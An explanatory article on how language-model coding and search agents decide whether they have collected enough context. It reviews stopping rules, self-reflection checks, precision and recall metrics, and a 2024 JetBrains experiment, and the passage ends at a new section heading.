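# Can language-model agents tell when they have gathered enough context?

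## What it means for gathered context to be sufficient

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. Some agents fix bugs in large software projects, and others answer questions by searching the web or a document collection. In both jobs, the agent starts with a short request and a large body of material it has not seen. It has to read some of that material, then stop and write the fix or the answer. Many systems ask the model itself whether it has read enough. Since 2024, several research groups have tested how well models can tell.

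### How an agent gathers context

Many agents follow the pattern in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which alternates reasoning and action. The model first writes a thought, a line or two of plain language about what it knows and what to look for. It then writes an action, such as a search query. Software around the model, called the harness, runs the action and appends the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and the cycle repeats. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the text, so later steps can build on it.

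The text that the model has in front of it at any step is its context. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, the context at step t is

c(t) = (o₁, a₁, …, o₍t−1₎, a₍t−1₎, o₍t₎)

where each o is an observation (a tool result, say) and each a is an action. Thoughts join the same sequence. Their question-answering agent had three actions on Wikipedia. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a page, "lookup" returned the next sentence containing a given string, and "finish" submitted an answer and ended the loop. The model chooses "finish" in the same way as it chooses "search", so stopping is one more action that it can get wrong.

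Agents that work on code run the same loop with other tools. In *JET*, Choi, Han and Lee (2026) studied agents that answer questions about a repository, the folder tree that holds a project's source code. Their agents had a text search, a file viewer and a read-only command line. The harness forced them to answer after 30 steps. A step limit is one kind of stopping rule, which is whatever ends the gathering of context. Other kinds include the model's own decision to stop and a cap on the amount of text collected.

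Some limit is unavoidable because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process in one call. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls for a single request and use up the window.

### Relevance and sufficiency

A single file or passage is relevant if it bears on the task, while the gathered context as a whole is sufficient if the task can be done correctly from it. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) take this distinction from legal scholarship on evidence. In that scholarship, an exhibit is relevant if it bears on a disputed fact, and the evidence is sufficient if a reasonable judge or jury could reach the finding from all the exhibits together.

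Their example, from a benchmark of questions about a user's past conversations, asks how many days a remote shutter release, a camera accessory, took to arrive. One stored message says it was ordered on February 5, and another says it arrived on February 10. A search that ranked messages by similarity to the question returned the order message and others about photography, but the arrival message fell below the cutoff. The agent replied with something about selling an old tripod. Everything the search returned was on topic, but it was insufficient because working out the answer, five days, requires both dates. The arrival message alone would have been insufficient for the same reason.

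A search tool that scores the relevance of items one at a time therefore doesn't directly show whether they are sufficient together. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that "relevant" can describe anything from a passage that contains the answer to one that merely shares a topic with the question, and it formally defines sufficiency for question answering. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) scores the completeness of the whole set of documents from 0 to 4. A set that lacks only a minor piece gets a 3, but in a bug fix that piece may be the file that still contains the bug.

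To repair software, an agent often has to understand code that it will not change. *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,136 software repair tasks, includes a case from Requests, a Python library for web communication. The agent found the right place to make the change and read two relevant methods of the class it was about to use, but it never read the constructor, the code that sets up a new object of that class. Its patch passed data to the constructor in the wrong form, and 26 tests failed.

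Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, separates finding the place to edit from knowing enough to edit it. To remove the first problem, he gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the files that the correct fix changes, for 70 bugs whose fixes span several files. The model could not run tests, and it solved 19 of the bugs. Some of the failures may be due to missing information from other files. But a model can also write a bad fix when it has everything it needs, so a failed task does not by itself show that the context was insufficient.

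### Precision, recall and F1

To score the gathering separately from the fix, benchmarks compare what an agent collected with a gold context, the set of files, passages or lines that the benchmark's makers count as needed. For *ContextBench*, experienced developers started from a known correct fix, traced the code it depends on, and marked a set that was meant to be sufficient and as compact as they could make it. If C is the collected set, G the gold context, and vertical bars count the items in a set, then

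Precision = |C ∩ G| / |C|

Recall = |C ∩ G| / |G|

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

Precision is the share of the collected items that belong to the gold context. Recall is the share of the gold context that the agent collected. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower value.

Suppose a bug fix needs four files. Agent A collects two files, both of them needed. Agent B collects ten, including all four.

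| | Files collected | Needed files among them | Precision | Recall | F1 | Enough for the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | No |
| Agent B | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.57 | Yes |

Agent A scores better on precision and F1, yet only agent B can complete the fix. High precision can offset a missing file in F1, but the fix requires all four files. The reversal does not depend on unusual numbers. An agent that collects n files, including all four required ones, has an F1 of 8/(n + 4), which is lower than agent A's score whenever n exceeds eight. An agent that collects three of the four files and nothing else has an F1 of 0.86, higher than either agent's, but still lacks a file it needs.

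Four files is a realistic number for the harder benchmarks. The gold contexts in *ContextBench* contain 4,548 files, about four per task. *On The Importance of Reasoning for Context Retrieval in Repository-Level Code Editing* (Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2024) uses one dataset in which the average change touches 4.3 files and another, SWE-bench Lite, in which every fix touches one. By Sam-Bodden's count, only 71 of the 500 fixes in the widely used SWE-bench Verified touch more than one file. When a fix touches a single file, finding that file can come close to finding enough context, so a benchmark of such fixes is a weak test of whether an agent can tell when it has enough.

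A gold context is an imperfect reference point. A different set of files might also support a correct fix, so a recall below 1.0 does not prove that something necessary is missing. Files outside the gold context may also help, so low precision does not mean that all the extra files were useless. An agent doing real work has no gold context. As Li and colleagues put it, "no oracle declares a set sufficient" at that stage. The agent can at least inspect each file it has opened and ask whether it bears on the task, but recall is harder to estimate because it depends on files the agent may never have seen.

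Wider searching often raises recall and lowers precision. In *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), coding agents that could search in natural language found more of the highly relevant files than agents limited to shell commands, but a smaller share of what they opened was relevant. But the number of searches is a poor guide to coverage. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined questions that some agents answered correctly and others did not. The agents that answered correctly made 14 fewer search calls on average, and their recall of the gold evidence was 54 percentage points higher.

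### Stopping too early and searching too long

Premature stopping means ending the search while something needed is still missing. It usually leads to a wrong answer or a partial fix, which may look finished. *ContextBench* has an example from Django, a framework for building websites that works with several database systems. A bug made Django ignore a time-zone setting. The agent searched for a function name that occurs only in the code for MySQL, and it repaired that code. It never opened the neighboring folders for SQLite and Oracle, which needed the same repair, even though it had seen them in a directory listing and had reproduced the bug in SQLite.

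Agents that shop online make a similar mistake. *CAVEAT* (2026) reviewed 200 records of purchasing tasks. In failed runs, the agent often compared only a few visible options before choosing an acceptable product. Agents often said they had searched enough in both failed and successful runs, so this claim was weak evidence that they had.

Over-search is the opposite error, continuing to search when further results no longer help. It wastes computation. Each tool result stays in the context, and the model processes the whole context again at every step, so Choi and colleagues note that the total text processed grows faster than the number of steps. If every step adds the same amount of text k, the model processes k × n(n + 1)/2 in total over n steps. Doubling the steps from ten to twenty therefore almost quadruples the total, from 55k to 210k.

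Too much text can also make the output worse. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens (word fragments) of context. All but one were less accurate with the longer context, and Llama 3.1 70B lost 27.7 percentage points. This evidence is indirect because no agent had gathered the text.

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) raised the number of searches allowed to one OpenAI model, o4-mini, from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions leveled off at about seven searches, while the cost per correct response kept rising. On questions that have no answer, such as who will be US president in 2075, more searching made the model worse from the start at abstention (declining to answer when the available information does not support an answer).

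An agent that misses a necessary file has probably failed, while one that opens six unnecessary files, like agent B, wastes some money but may still produce a good fix. This favors searching more, up to the point where cost or distraction outweighs the chance of finding something new. That point differs from task to task.

### Judging, estimating and acting

Asking an agent whether it has enough context draws on three abilities, and an agent can have one without the others.

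Judging given material means deciding whether the task can be done from a fixed collection. Researchers can test this without any search by giving a model a question and some passages, then comparing its verdict with a known label. Agent A has two of the four files, so the right verdict is "not enough".

Estimating what is missing requires more. Agent A would have to work out that about half of the needed code is still unread, and ideally which half, perhaps the files that call the function it is about to change. A model might detect that something is missing without knowing where to look. In the Django case, the context already contained the clues, two folder names and a bug that appeared in SQLite, but the agent did not draw the inference.

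Acting on the judgement means stopping when the context is sufficient, and otherwise searching further or abstaining. Choi and colleagues describe an agent that said it understood a system but kept making tool calls. The agent, a small model called Qwen3-8B, had to explain how tox, a Python testing tool, turns a short label such as "py310" into the path of an installed version of Python. After 11 tool calls it had read the relevant code and wrote that it had "a good understanding of the system". It then made 18 more calls, until the harness forced an answer, which scored 32 out of 50. A copy of the same model with different training read the same code in its first 11 steps, answered at once and scored 41. A single comparison between two differently trained copies cannot show that the extra calls lowered the score.

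Agents that fix code can get stuck in the same way. *RepoMirage* (2026) altered repositories so that tasks required more knowledge of the surrounding code. The agents read more files before their first edit, but after a round of exploration they also became more likely to explore again and less likely to move on to editing.

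## How coding agents are prompted to check their context

After a coding agent has done some searching, its harness can send the model a separate prompt to judge whether the collected code is enough for the task. Kovrigin and colleagues call this self-reflection and trace it to a 2023 method in which a model reviewed its own finished work.

### From checking the output to checking the input

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one language model for three jobs, each with its own prompt. The model writes a first output, comments on it, and then rewrites it in light of the comments. Write M for the model, x for the task, y for the output, f for the feedback, p for a prompt, and ‖ for joining texts end to end. Then

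y(0) = M(p_generate ‖ x)

f(t) = M(p_feedback ‖ x ‖ y(t))

y(t+1) = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y(0) ‖ f(0) ‖ … ‖ y(t) ‖ f(t))

The second and third lines repeat until the feedback contains a stop signal or the loop reaches a set number of rounds, at most four in the experiments. The method requires no extra training.

Self-Refine worked well where a reader can easily see what is wrong with a draft. The share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3 to 36.0 percent. Its accuracy on math problems barely changed, from 92.9 to 93.1 percent, which Madaan and colleagues attribute to the model's failure to notice its errors. ChatGPT solved 74.8 percent of the math problems at the first attempt, but its feedback said everything looked good on 94 percent of them. If both figures cover the same problems, it approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. The gains grew to 5 percent or more when an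 outside source indicated which answers were wrong, so the model could often fix mistakes that it could not detect.

To check the input instead, the collected context c(t) takes the place of the output y(t):

verdict(t) = M(p_check ‖ x ‖ c(t))

A negative verdict now leads to another search instead of a rewrite. This makes the model's job harder because a missing file is not in the text the model is reading, as a mistake in a draft would be.

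Specific feedback also mattered in *Self-Refine*. In the program-speed task, ChatGPT scored 27.5 with feedback on a concrete flaw, 26.0 with generic advice to improve efficiency, and 24.8 with no feedback. For an agent gathering code, specific feedback would be "read the constructor of this class", and generic feedback would be "search more".

### AutoCodeRover's search procedure

*AutoCodeRover* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) is an early coding agent with a context check. Its input is the project's code and an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request. One agent collects context and picks the places to change, and a second writes the patch.

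The first agent has seven search tools, which look up parts of a program by name:

- Two tools find a class, either anywhere in the project or in a given file, and return an outline of it that includes the names of its methods.
- Three tools find a method in the project, in a given class or in a given file, and return its full code.
- Two tools find a piece of code in the project or in a given file, and return it with three lines on either side.

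The outlines keep the context short, because a long context can distract the model when it writes the patch. They also give the model names to search for next.

At the start of each round, the model reads the issue and any code found so far, then chooses the searches it considers necessary, often several at once. The harness runs them, adds the results to the context, and prompts the model to analyze whether the current context is sufficient for understanding the issue. If the model judges that it is not, a new round begins. Otherwise, the model names the locations to change and hands over to the second agent, which gets up to three attempts at a usable patch. A run ends when there is a patch or after ten rounds of searching.

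```
context = issue
repeat at most 10 times:
    searches = model_chooses_searches(context)
    context  = context + run(searches)
    if model_judges_sufficient(context):
        locations = model_names_locations(context)
        return write_patch(locations, context)
end the run
```

Zhang and colleagues chose to have the model search in rounds so that it would gather neither too little context nor too much. For example, one issue from Django, the web framework, mentions a method called "add_item". A search for that name returns one method that is clearly relevant, and the model might mistake it for sufficient context, although it may not reveal the cause of the problem. Running every possible search at once can return too much text for the model to understand or even to fit in its context window.

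Another Django issue shows the loop working. The user wanted the error message for an invalid menu choice to include the rejected value. In the first round, the model looked up two classes and guessed that each had a method called "clean". One did not, but its outline listed two methods the issue had not mentioned, "to_python" and "validate". The model read both in the next round, saw that "to_python" raised the error without the value, and then judged the context sufficient. The resulting patch differed from the developers' patch but passed their tests.

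The more common default is not to ask the model whether it has enough context. Kovrigin and colleagues describe a rule, used in frameworks such as LangChain, that runs the loop until the model first replies without calling a tool.

```
context = request
repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply has no tool call:
        return reply
    context = context + reply + run(reply.tool_call)
```

A prompt for a search agent on the code-sharing site GitCode instructs the model that, if it thinks the collected information is enough to finish the task, it should answer without any tool call and state that it has finished.

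By default, the model doesn't have to state whether it has enough context, so an outsider can only infer its judgement from the fact that it stopped searching. Even that sign can be missing in a coding agent, because editing a file is also a tool call, and the model may call the editor instead of the search tool. AutoCodeRover's check requires an extra judgement in every round, but it produces an explicit answer that researchers can compare with a gold context.

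A third kind of loop continues until no leads remain. In *OrcaLoca* (2025), an agent that locates bugs, the model reads each new search result, suggests possible bug locations and proposes further searches, which go into a queue. It gives its final answer when the queue is empty. But an empty queue shows only that the model has no more searches to propose. A file that nothing in the collected code points to would never enter the queue.

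AutoCodeRover fixed 57 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, and SWE-agent, which worked through shell commands, fixed 54. AutoCodeRover used about 37,000 tokens per issue, while SWE-agent used about 245,000. The two agents also had different search tools, so the comparison doesn't show whether the context check caused either difference. Kovrigin and colleagues later tested stopping rules separately.

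The failures are more informative about the check. Zhang and colleagues categorized the best of three runs on each issue. In 18.7 percent of the issues, the agent had patched the wrong file, and in another 20.7 percent it had patched the right file in the wrong place. The agent normally writes a patch only after the model has judged its context sufficient, so in many of these cases the model probably made that judgment without having identified the right code. In some cases, though, the model may have retrieved the right code and misread it.

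Outside information sometimes helped the agent find code that the issue did not mention. One bug report described data loss using two example classes, "Product" and "Order". The agent searched for those names, which only illustrated the bug, and found nothing useful. In another run, Zhang and colleagues gave it a list of suspicious methods from a program that compares which code runs in passing and failing tests. The agent looked up two methods on the list, including the one the developers had changed to fix the bug. Across the benchmark, such lists raised the number of fixed issues from 57 to 66. However, the lists came from tests written by the projects' developers, and a new bug may have no test that exposes it.

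Zhang and colleagues let the model decide when to end the search, but wrote that leaving such decisions to it "may not always be enough". They suggested that an agent that gets stuck should ask a human developer. The follow-up system, *SpecRover* (Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2024), added a reviewer agent that vets the finished patch and gives a measure of confidence in it. Checking the output in this way is closer to the original *Self-Refine* than checking the context is.

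### How developers word the check

Serena, a toolkit that gives a language model tools for navigating and editing code, offers the check as a tool. According to Glama's *Think About Collected Information*, the model should "ALWAYS" call this tool after a non-trivial series of searches, to consider whether the information is "sufficient and relevant". The tool takes no input and only returns a fixed kind of prompt for the model to answer. It never examines the collected files, so the quality of the check depends entirely on the model. Serena also has a companion tool, described in Glama's *Think About Task Adherence*, which the model should call before changing any code, to consider whether it is still on track.

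Serena's description combines relevance and sufficiency in one question. A model could answer it by confirming that every file it has read is on topic, which is easier than judging whether it has read enough. The documentation gives no measurements of whether the tool improves results.

Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025) does report measurements, but for a more general tool. The tool adds the model's written thought to the log. Willison, in *The "think" tool*, points out that it "does nothing at all" beyond that. The model can use it in the middle of a task to consider whether it has all the information it needs. Anthropic also advised developers to add examples from their own field, including some that show how to check for missing information.

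Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations. On airline tasks, the success rate rose from 37.0 percent without the tool to 57.0 percent with the tool and a prompt containing worked examples. On retail tasks, the tool alone raised the success rate from 78.3 to 81.2 percent. On SWE-bench, the average gain was 1.6 percent. These gains do not measure context checking by itself, because the model could use the tool for any kind of reasoning, such as working through an airline's refund rules, and the largest gain also depended on the added examples.

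OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* is more concrete about what counts as enough context. It includes a sample prompt, for developers who find that the model searches too much, with two criteria for stopping early. The first is that the model can identify exactly what to change, and the second is that about 70 percent of the top search results point to the same part of the code.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* has a similar prompt headed "Early stop (act if any)", so meeting one criterion is enough. Such criteria are easier for a model to check than sufficiency in general, but both are mainly about finding the place to edit. In the Requests case from *ContextBench*, the agent could name the content to change but still failed because it had not read the constructor it was about to use. In the Django time-zone case, the search results converged on the MySQL code, but SQLite and Oracle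 needed the same repair. The *GPT-5 prompting guide* partly covers the problem in the Requests case, because it also tells the model to trace code that it will modify or "whose contracts you rely on", which would include that constructor.

The sample prompt also includes an instruction to search again if validation fails or new unknowns appear. This makes stopping early less risky, since the agent can resume searching after a failed test. The instruction helps less when no test covers the file the agent missed.

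For stricter limits, OpenAI suggests giving the model a budget, such as at most two tool calls, and permission to answer even if the answer might not be fully correct. If the model thinks it needs longer, it should report its findings and open questions to the user. For models that stop too early, the same guide has a prompt instructing them to keep going until they are sure the problem is solved.

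The right wording depends on the model. The team behind the code editor Cursor used to prompt models to be "THOROUGH" and to get the "FULL picture" before replying. According to OpenAI, this worked with older models, but on small tasks it often made GPT-5 search repeatedly for information it already had. Cursor's team softened the language and reported better decisions about when to search, without giving figures. OpenAI's later advice again encouraged persistence. *OpenAI Publishes Official Prompt Guidance for GPT-5.4*, a news summary, quotes the instruction "do not stop early" for cases where another tool call would probably improve the result materially.

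### Separate checks and ordinary reasoning

By 2026, some developers had made the check part of the model's ordinary reasoning. In a note added to its article in December 2025, Anthropic recommended extended thinking, the model's built-in reasoning mode, over a dedicated "think" tool in most cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to define the desired outcome and the criteria for success, then let the model decide how to get there.

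*NINJA* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach in an agent that locates the code behind an issue. One model, the navigator, keeps a list of suspicious functions, a list of explored files and a queue of files still to inspect. It sends other models, the inspectors, to read individual files and the code connected to them. At every step, the navigator reviews its lists and chooses whether to search, send out inspectors or exit. It exits if it considers the evidence sufficient, so it still has to judge sufficiency, but it does so while choosing its next action.

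Some agents still use separate checks. Serena has a tool for this, and a research agent on GitCode uses a supervisor prompt to judge whether new information covers a written list of missing evidence. The list gives the model something definite to compare with its results, but the check can miss evidence that the list leaves out.

| Design | Who raises the question | When | What counts as enough | Does the answer bind the agent? |
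|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeRover | The harness | After every round of searches | Context sufficient to understand the issue | Yes, it decides between another round and a patch |
| Default loop | Nobody | No set time | The model's unstated judgement | Yes, a reply without a tool call ends the loop |
| OrcaLoca | The prompt asks for further searches | After every search result | No searches left in the queue | An empty queue leads to the final answer |
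| NINJA | The navigator, while choosing an action | At every step | Evidence sufficient to name the locations | Yes, "exit" ends the search, as do step and token limits |
| Serena | The model, by calling a tool | After a series of searches | Information "sufficient and relevant" | No |
| Anthropic's "think" tool | The model, by calling a tool | Whenever it chooses | All the information needed to proceed | No |
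| OpenAI's sample prompt | The developer, in advance | Throughout the search | Exact content to change, or converging results | Only if the model follows the instruction |

An agent's answer about whether it has enough context can have no effect if the agent isn't required to act on it. The Qwen3-8B agent wrote that it had a good understanding of the code and then made 18 more tool calls, in a loop where that statement triggered nothing. In AutoCodeRover, a verdict of "sufficient" would have ended the search at that point. A mistaken verdict does more harm under that rule, because the agent goes on to write a patch without the code it has missed.

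## The 2024 JetBrains experiment on when to stop searching a codebase

In June 2024, Kovrigin and colleagues at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, studied how coding agents search for context, separately from how they write the fix. They compared several ways of ending the search, including a self-reflection step, and scored the code collected with each. They concluded that more reasoning improves the precision of the collected code, but that the model still cannot tell when it has enough.

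Their results support the first half of that conclusion well. The second half may also be right, but they tested it only indirectly, because they never scored the model's judgments about whether it had enough context.

### The tasks, the tools and the stopping rules

The team used two sets of tasks. The first was SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 issues from Python projects. These were chosen to be self-contained, so the set excludes any issue whose fix edits more than one file, creates or deletes a file, or makes more than three separate edits. Finding the one file can still be hard, because projects in the full benchmark have about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code on average, not counting tests (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *SWE-bench*). The second set was LCA Code Editing, which has 119 tasks whose changes touch 4.3 files on average.

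The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo. It searched either with plain text search, which finds passages containing given words, or with code-aware tools, which look up parts of a program such as classes and functions. Kovrigin and colleagues combined these tools with three stopping rules:

- Under the length rule, the agent searches until it has collected at least 500 tokens, or roughly 50 lines of code.
- Under the tool-call rule, the search ends at the first reply without a tool call, as in the default loop.
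- Under the self-reflection rule, the search ends when the model says, in a separate check, that it has enough.

The length rule needs no judgement from the model, so it serves as a baseline. The most elaborate variant was AutoCodeRover, which has its own search tools and checks the context after every round.

The gold context was the code that the developers edited in the real fix. Kovrigin and colleagues measured precision and recall for whole files and for entities, the smaller units of code within each file.

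### What the agents collected

Neither self-reflection nor the tool-call rule had the higher file recall on both datasets.

| | Tool-call rule | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|
| File recall, SWE-bench Lite | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| Average context, SWE-bench Lite | 402 tokens | 306 tokens |
| File recall, LCA Code Editing | 36.8% | 31.4% |
| Entity recall, LCA Code Editing | 11.9% | 12.6% |

Each SWE-bench Lite issue has only one file to find, so average file recall is the share of issues in which the agent found that file. With self-reflection, the agent found the file in about 152 of the 300 issues and ended without it in about 148. With the tool-call rule, it found the file in about 137. The agent also collected 24 percent less text with self-reflection than with the tool-call rule.

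On LCA Code Editing, self-reflection lowered file recall by 5.4 percentage points but slightly raised entity recall. The agent therefore found fewer of the edited files without finding less of the edited code.

Kovrigin and colleagues also calculated how precision and recall correlated with context length and with the level of reasoning, which is lowest under the length rule and highest in AutoCodeRover. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

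| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Precision and reasoning level | above 0.7 |
| Recall and context length | 0.5 |
| Recall and reasoning level | 0.1 |

The recall results support the team's conclusion. If a model could recognize insufficient context, it would keep searching until it found the missing code, so setups that rely more on the model's judgement should have higher recall. But recall hardly varied with the reasoning level, and it rose with the amount of text collected. Precision did rise with the reasoning level, so the extra reasoning mainly affected which code the agent collected.

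### Why precision can rise while the judgement stays weak

An agent can judge the relevance of a file by reading it, but a gap in the context concerns code that the agent has not read. If h is the number of needed files that the agent has collected and u the number that it has not, then

Recall = h / (h + u)

The model can estimate h, and with it precision, by comparing each collected file with the issue, but u depends on files it has not read. Agent A in the earlier example had two of the four needed files, so its recall was 0.5. If the fix had needed only those two files, the agent's recall would have been 1.0, even though it could have seen the same text.

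Models can often judge a file's relevance from its path alone. Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-14B to rank 100 candidate files for each issue in SWE-bench Lite. The version given each file's path and up to 50 of its opening lines ranked the right file first for 57.0 percent of issues. The version given only the path did so for 55.7 percent. A path such as "auth/login.py" strongly suggests that the file matters for a login bug, but it gives little indication of what other code the fix requires.

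A model with this skill can skip unpromising files, which raises precision. But skipping them doesn't help the model find relevant files it has missed, so recall may not change.

The collected code contains some clues about what is missing. If a function calls another function that the agent has not opened, the model can see the name and look it up. Zhang and colleagues suggested adding an analysis of which functions call which to AutoCodeRover, so that it could find relevant methods that the issue does not mention. But most functions call others that have nothing to do with the bug, so the model would still have to decide which of the unread functions matter.

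People have the same difficulty. Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* studied lawyers and paralegals searching a collection of roughly 350,000 pages. According to *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015), they searched for 51 requests, each time until they believed they had seen at least 75 percent of the relevant documents. On average they had found about 20 percent, though about 80 percent of what they retrieved was relevant.

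Document reviewers now have tools for deciding when to stop searching. According to *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023), a common approach is to estimate the total number of relevant documents in the collection, including those nobody has read yet, and alert the reviewer when the target share has been found. A self-reflection prompt usually provides no such estimate, because the model sees only the issue and the code it has already collected.

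### How well the results support the conclusion

Some results on SWE-bench Lite count against the team's conclusion. AutoCodeRover matched the length rule's recall with a shorter context, and self-reflection beat the tool-call rule with less text. If recall depended only on how much text an agent collected, both should have done worse. AutoCodeRover's result is harder to interpret because its search tools may have helped it as much as its context check did.

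The fall in file recall on LCA Code Editing fits the conclusion better. The results on the two datasets are what one would expect from a model that mistakes relevant context for sufficient context. Such a model can stop at the first clearly relevant file, which is often right when a fix touches one file but too early when it touches four. Multiplying the average recall by 4.3 files suggests that the agent found roughly 1.4 edited files with self-reflection and 1.6 with the tool-call rule. The slight rise in entity recall doesn't fit this explanation well, because an agent that stopped too early should also have found less of the edited code.

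Both differences may also be partly due to chance. If the two results on SWE-bench Lite came from separate samples of 300 issues, a gap of at least five points would appear about one time in five even if the rules were equally good. The agents worked on the same issues, so an issue-by-issue comparison could give a firmer answer. Repeated runs of a search agent can also differ a lot. Zhang and colleagues ran AutoCodeRover with GPT-4 on these issues three times, and its total rises from 57 fixes to 78 if a success in any run counts.

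The correlations are uncertain for a similar reason. Three stopping rules with two sets of tools, plus AutoCodeRover, make seven setups, or 14 results over the two datasets. If each result counts as one data point, the 95 percent confidence intervals are approximately as follows:

| Quantities compared | Correlation | 95% interval with 14 data points |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and reasoning level | 0.7 | 0.27 to 0.90 |
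| Recall and context length | 0.5 | −0.04 to 0.81 |
| Recall and reasoning level | 0.1 | −0.45 to 0.60 |

The interval for the link between reasoning and precision is clearly above zero. The other two intervals overlap too much to establish that context length matters more for recall than reasoning does. The true uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals show, because results on the same dataset are not independent.

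Context length may also hide a benefit of reasoning. Setups with more reasoning tended to collect less text in the comparisons above, and less text usually means lower recall. A partial correlation estimates the link between reasoning and recall among setups with equal context length. If r is the correlation between reasoning level and context length, it equals

(0.1 − 0.5r) / √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − r²))

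The result would be 0.12 if r were 0, almost the same as before, and 0.47 if r were −0.5. The value of −0.5 is only an illustration, but it shows that a correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a sizable benefit from reasoning. A model that reaches the same recall with less text may be judging quite well when to stop.

### The verdicts that nobody scored

Kovrigin and colleagues scored only the context that remained at the end of the search, which also depends on how good the model is at searching. They could have tested its judgement directly by recording, after each self-reflection step, the model's answer on whether it had enough context and comparing that answer with the gold context. This would have shown how often the model judged an insufficient context sufficient, or the reverse.

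A simple model of the process shows how much this matters. Suppose a fix needs one file, and an agent that has not found it has a chance q of finding it in each round. If the file is still missing after a round, the model wrongly says "enough" with probability f, which ends the search. Otherwise the agent tries again, with no limit on the number of rounds. The chance that it ends with the file is

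Recall = q / (q + (1 − q)f)

Very different values of f lead to the recall of 50.6 percent that self-reflection achieved on SWE-bench Lite:

| Chance of finding the file in a round (q) | Chance of wrongly saying "enough" (f) | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | about 51% |
| 30% | 42% | about 51% |
| 50% | 98% | about 51% |

Final recall alone cannot separate poor judgement from poor search. In the first row, the model detects the gap 89 percent of the time but is bad at searching. In the last row, it almost never detects the gap, but half of its searches succeed immediately. Real searches are less regular than this, since a model with no new queries to try may repeat earlier ones.

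A model might also notice that something is missing but be unable to work out what it is, or a run might end because of a technical limit. The roughly 148 issues without the needed file are therefore not an exact count of wrong verdicts. The check was still a poor safeguard, because an agent that used it failed to collect the file about half the time.

### Edited code as the standard for enough

The gold context contained only the code that the developers had changed, so also reading the definition of a function it was about to call would lower an agent's precision without raising its recall. Jimenez and colleagues warn that even the complete edited files may not include all the context needed to understand how the software will behave. The gold contexts in *ContextBench*, which include code that a fix depends on, average about 460 lines per task. The reflecting agent's 306 tokens on SWE-bench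 Lite are roughly 30 lines. The *ContextBench* tasks are harder, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of these short contexts lacked code that the fix depended on.

An experiment by Sam-Bodden also offers evidence that edited code is a reasonable standard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 19 of 70 bugs when it saw the whole files and 25 when it saw mainly the parts to be edited. The difference was not statistically significant, and the shorter version also revealed where to make the changes. Still, removing most of the surrounding code did no visible harm. The result may not carry over to agents that can test their work and read more.

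File recall can make a search look more successful than it was. In the LCA results, the agent using self-reflection found 31.4 percent of the edited files but only 12.6 percent of the edited entities, so it often opened the right file without collecting the code that needed to change. Chen and colleagues found the same gap in other systems, which often ranked the right file first but then picked the wrong function, even when the right one was among the candidates.

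### No patches and one model

A higher recall score does not guarantee a better fix. In *The Recall Trap*, Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) had gpt-5.6-sol write patches for 500 issues, giving it 12 code excerpts per issue and no chance to search further. The excerpts came from 12 different files in one version, while in the other, several could come from the same file.

| | One excerpt per file | Several excerpts per file |
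|---|---|---|
| Excerpts included a file that needed editing | 87.8% | 80.6% |
| Issues solved | 39.2% | 46.8% |

Taking one excerpt per file covered more files but showed less of each. The model more often saw part of the right file but solved fewer issues. The effect reversed when a keyword search chose the excerpts, and Adkins and Trapaidze did not detect it in agents that could open files freely. The finding is most relevant to systems that pass a short, fixed context to a model that writes the patch.

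Jimenez and colleagues also found that recall and fixes moved in opposite directions. When they let keyword search fill up to 50,000 tokens of context instead of 13,000, average file recall rose from 29.6 to 51.1 percent, but the share of issues Claude 2 solved fell from 1.96 to 1.22 percent.

Kovrigin and colleagues did not test any patches, so they could not check whether the contexts with higher recall were more useful. Testing patches from GPT-3.5 Turbo would probably have revealed little, because a version of that model solved only one of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite when Jimenez and colleagues tested it. A stronger model could have written the patches from the same contexts.

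The experiment also tested only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which limits how far its conclusion extends. When Zhang and colleagues ran AutoCodeRover with GPT-4 on the same 300 issues, it edited the right file in about three quarters of them. That figure counts the best of three runs and measures editing, so it is not directly comparable with GPT-3.5 Turbo's 50.6 percent with self-reflection. But it suggests that GPT-3.5 Turbo missed some files in the JetBrains experiment because it was a weaker, early model. Newer models still miss files on harder tasks. In *ContextBench*, agents using GPT-5 collected between 61 and 73 percent of the needed files.

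## ContextBench: what newer coding agents find, miss and leave unused

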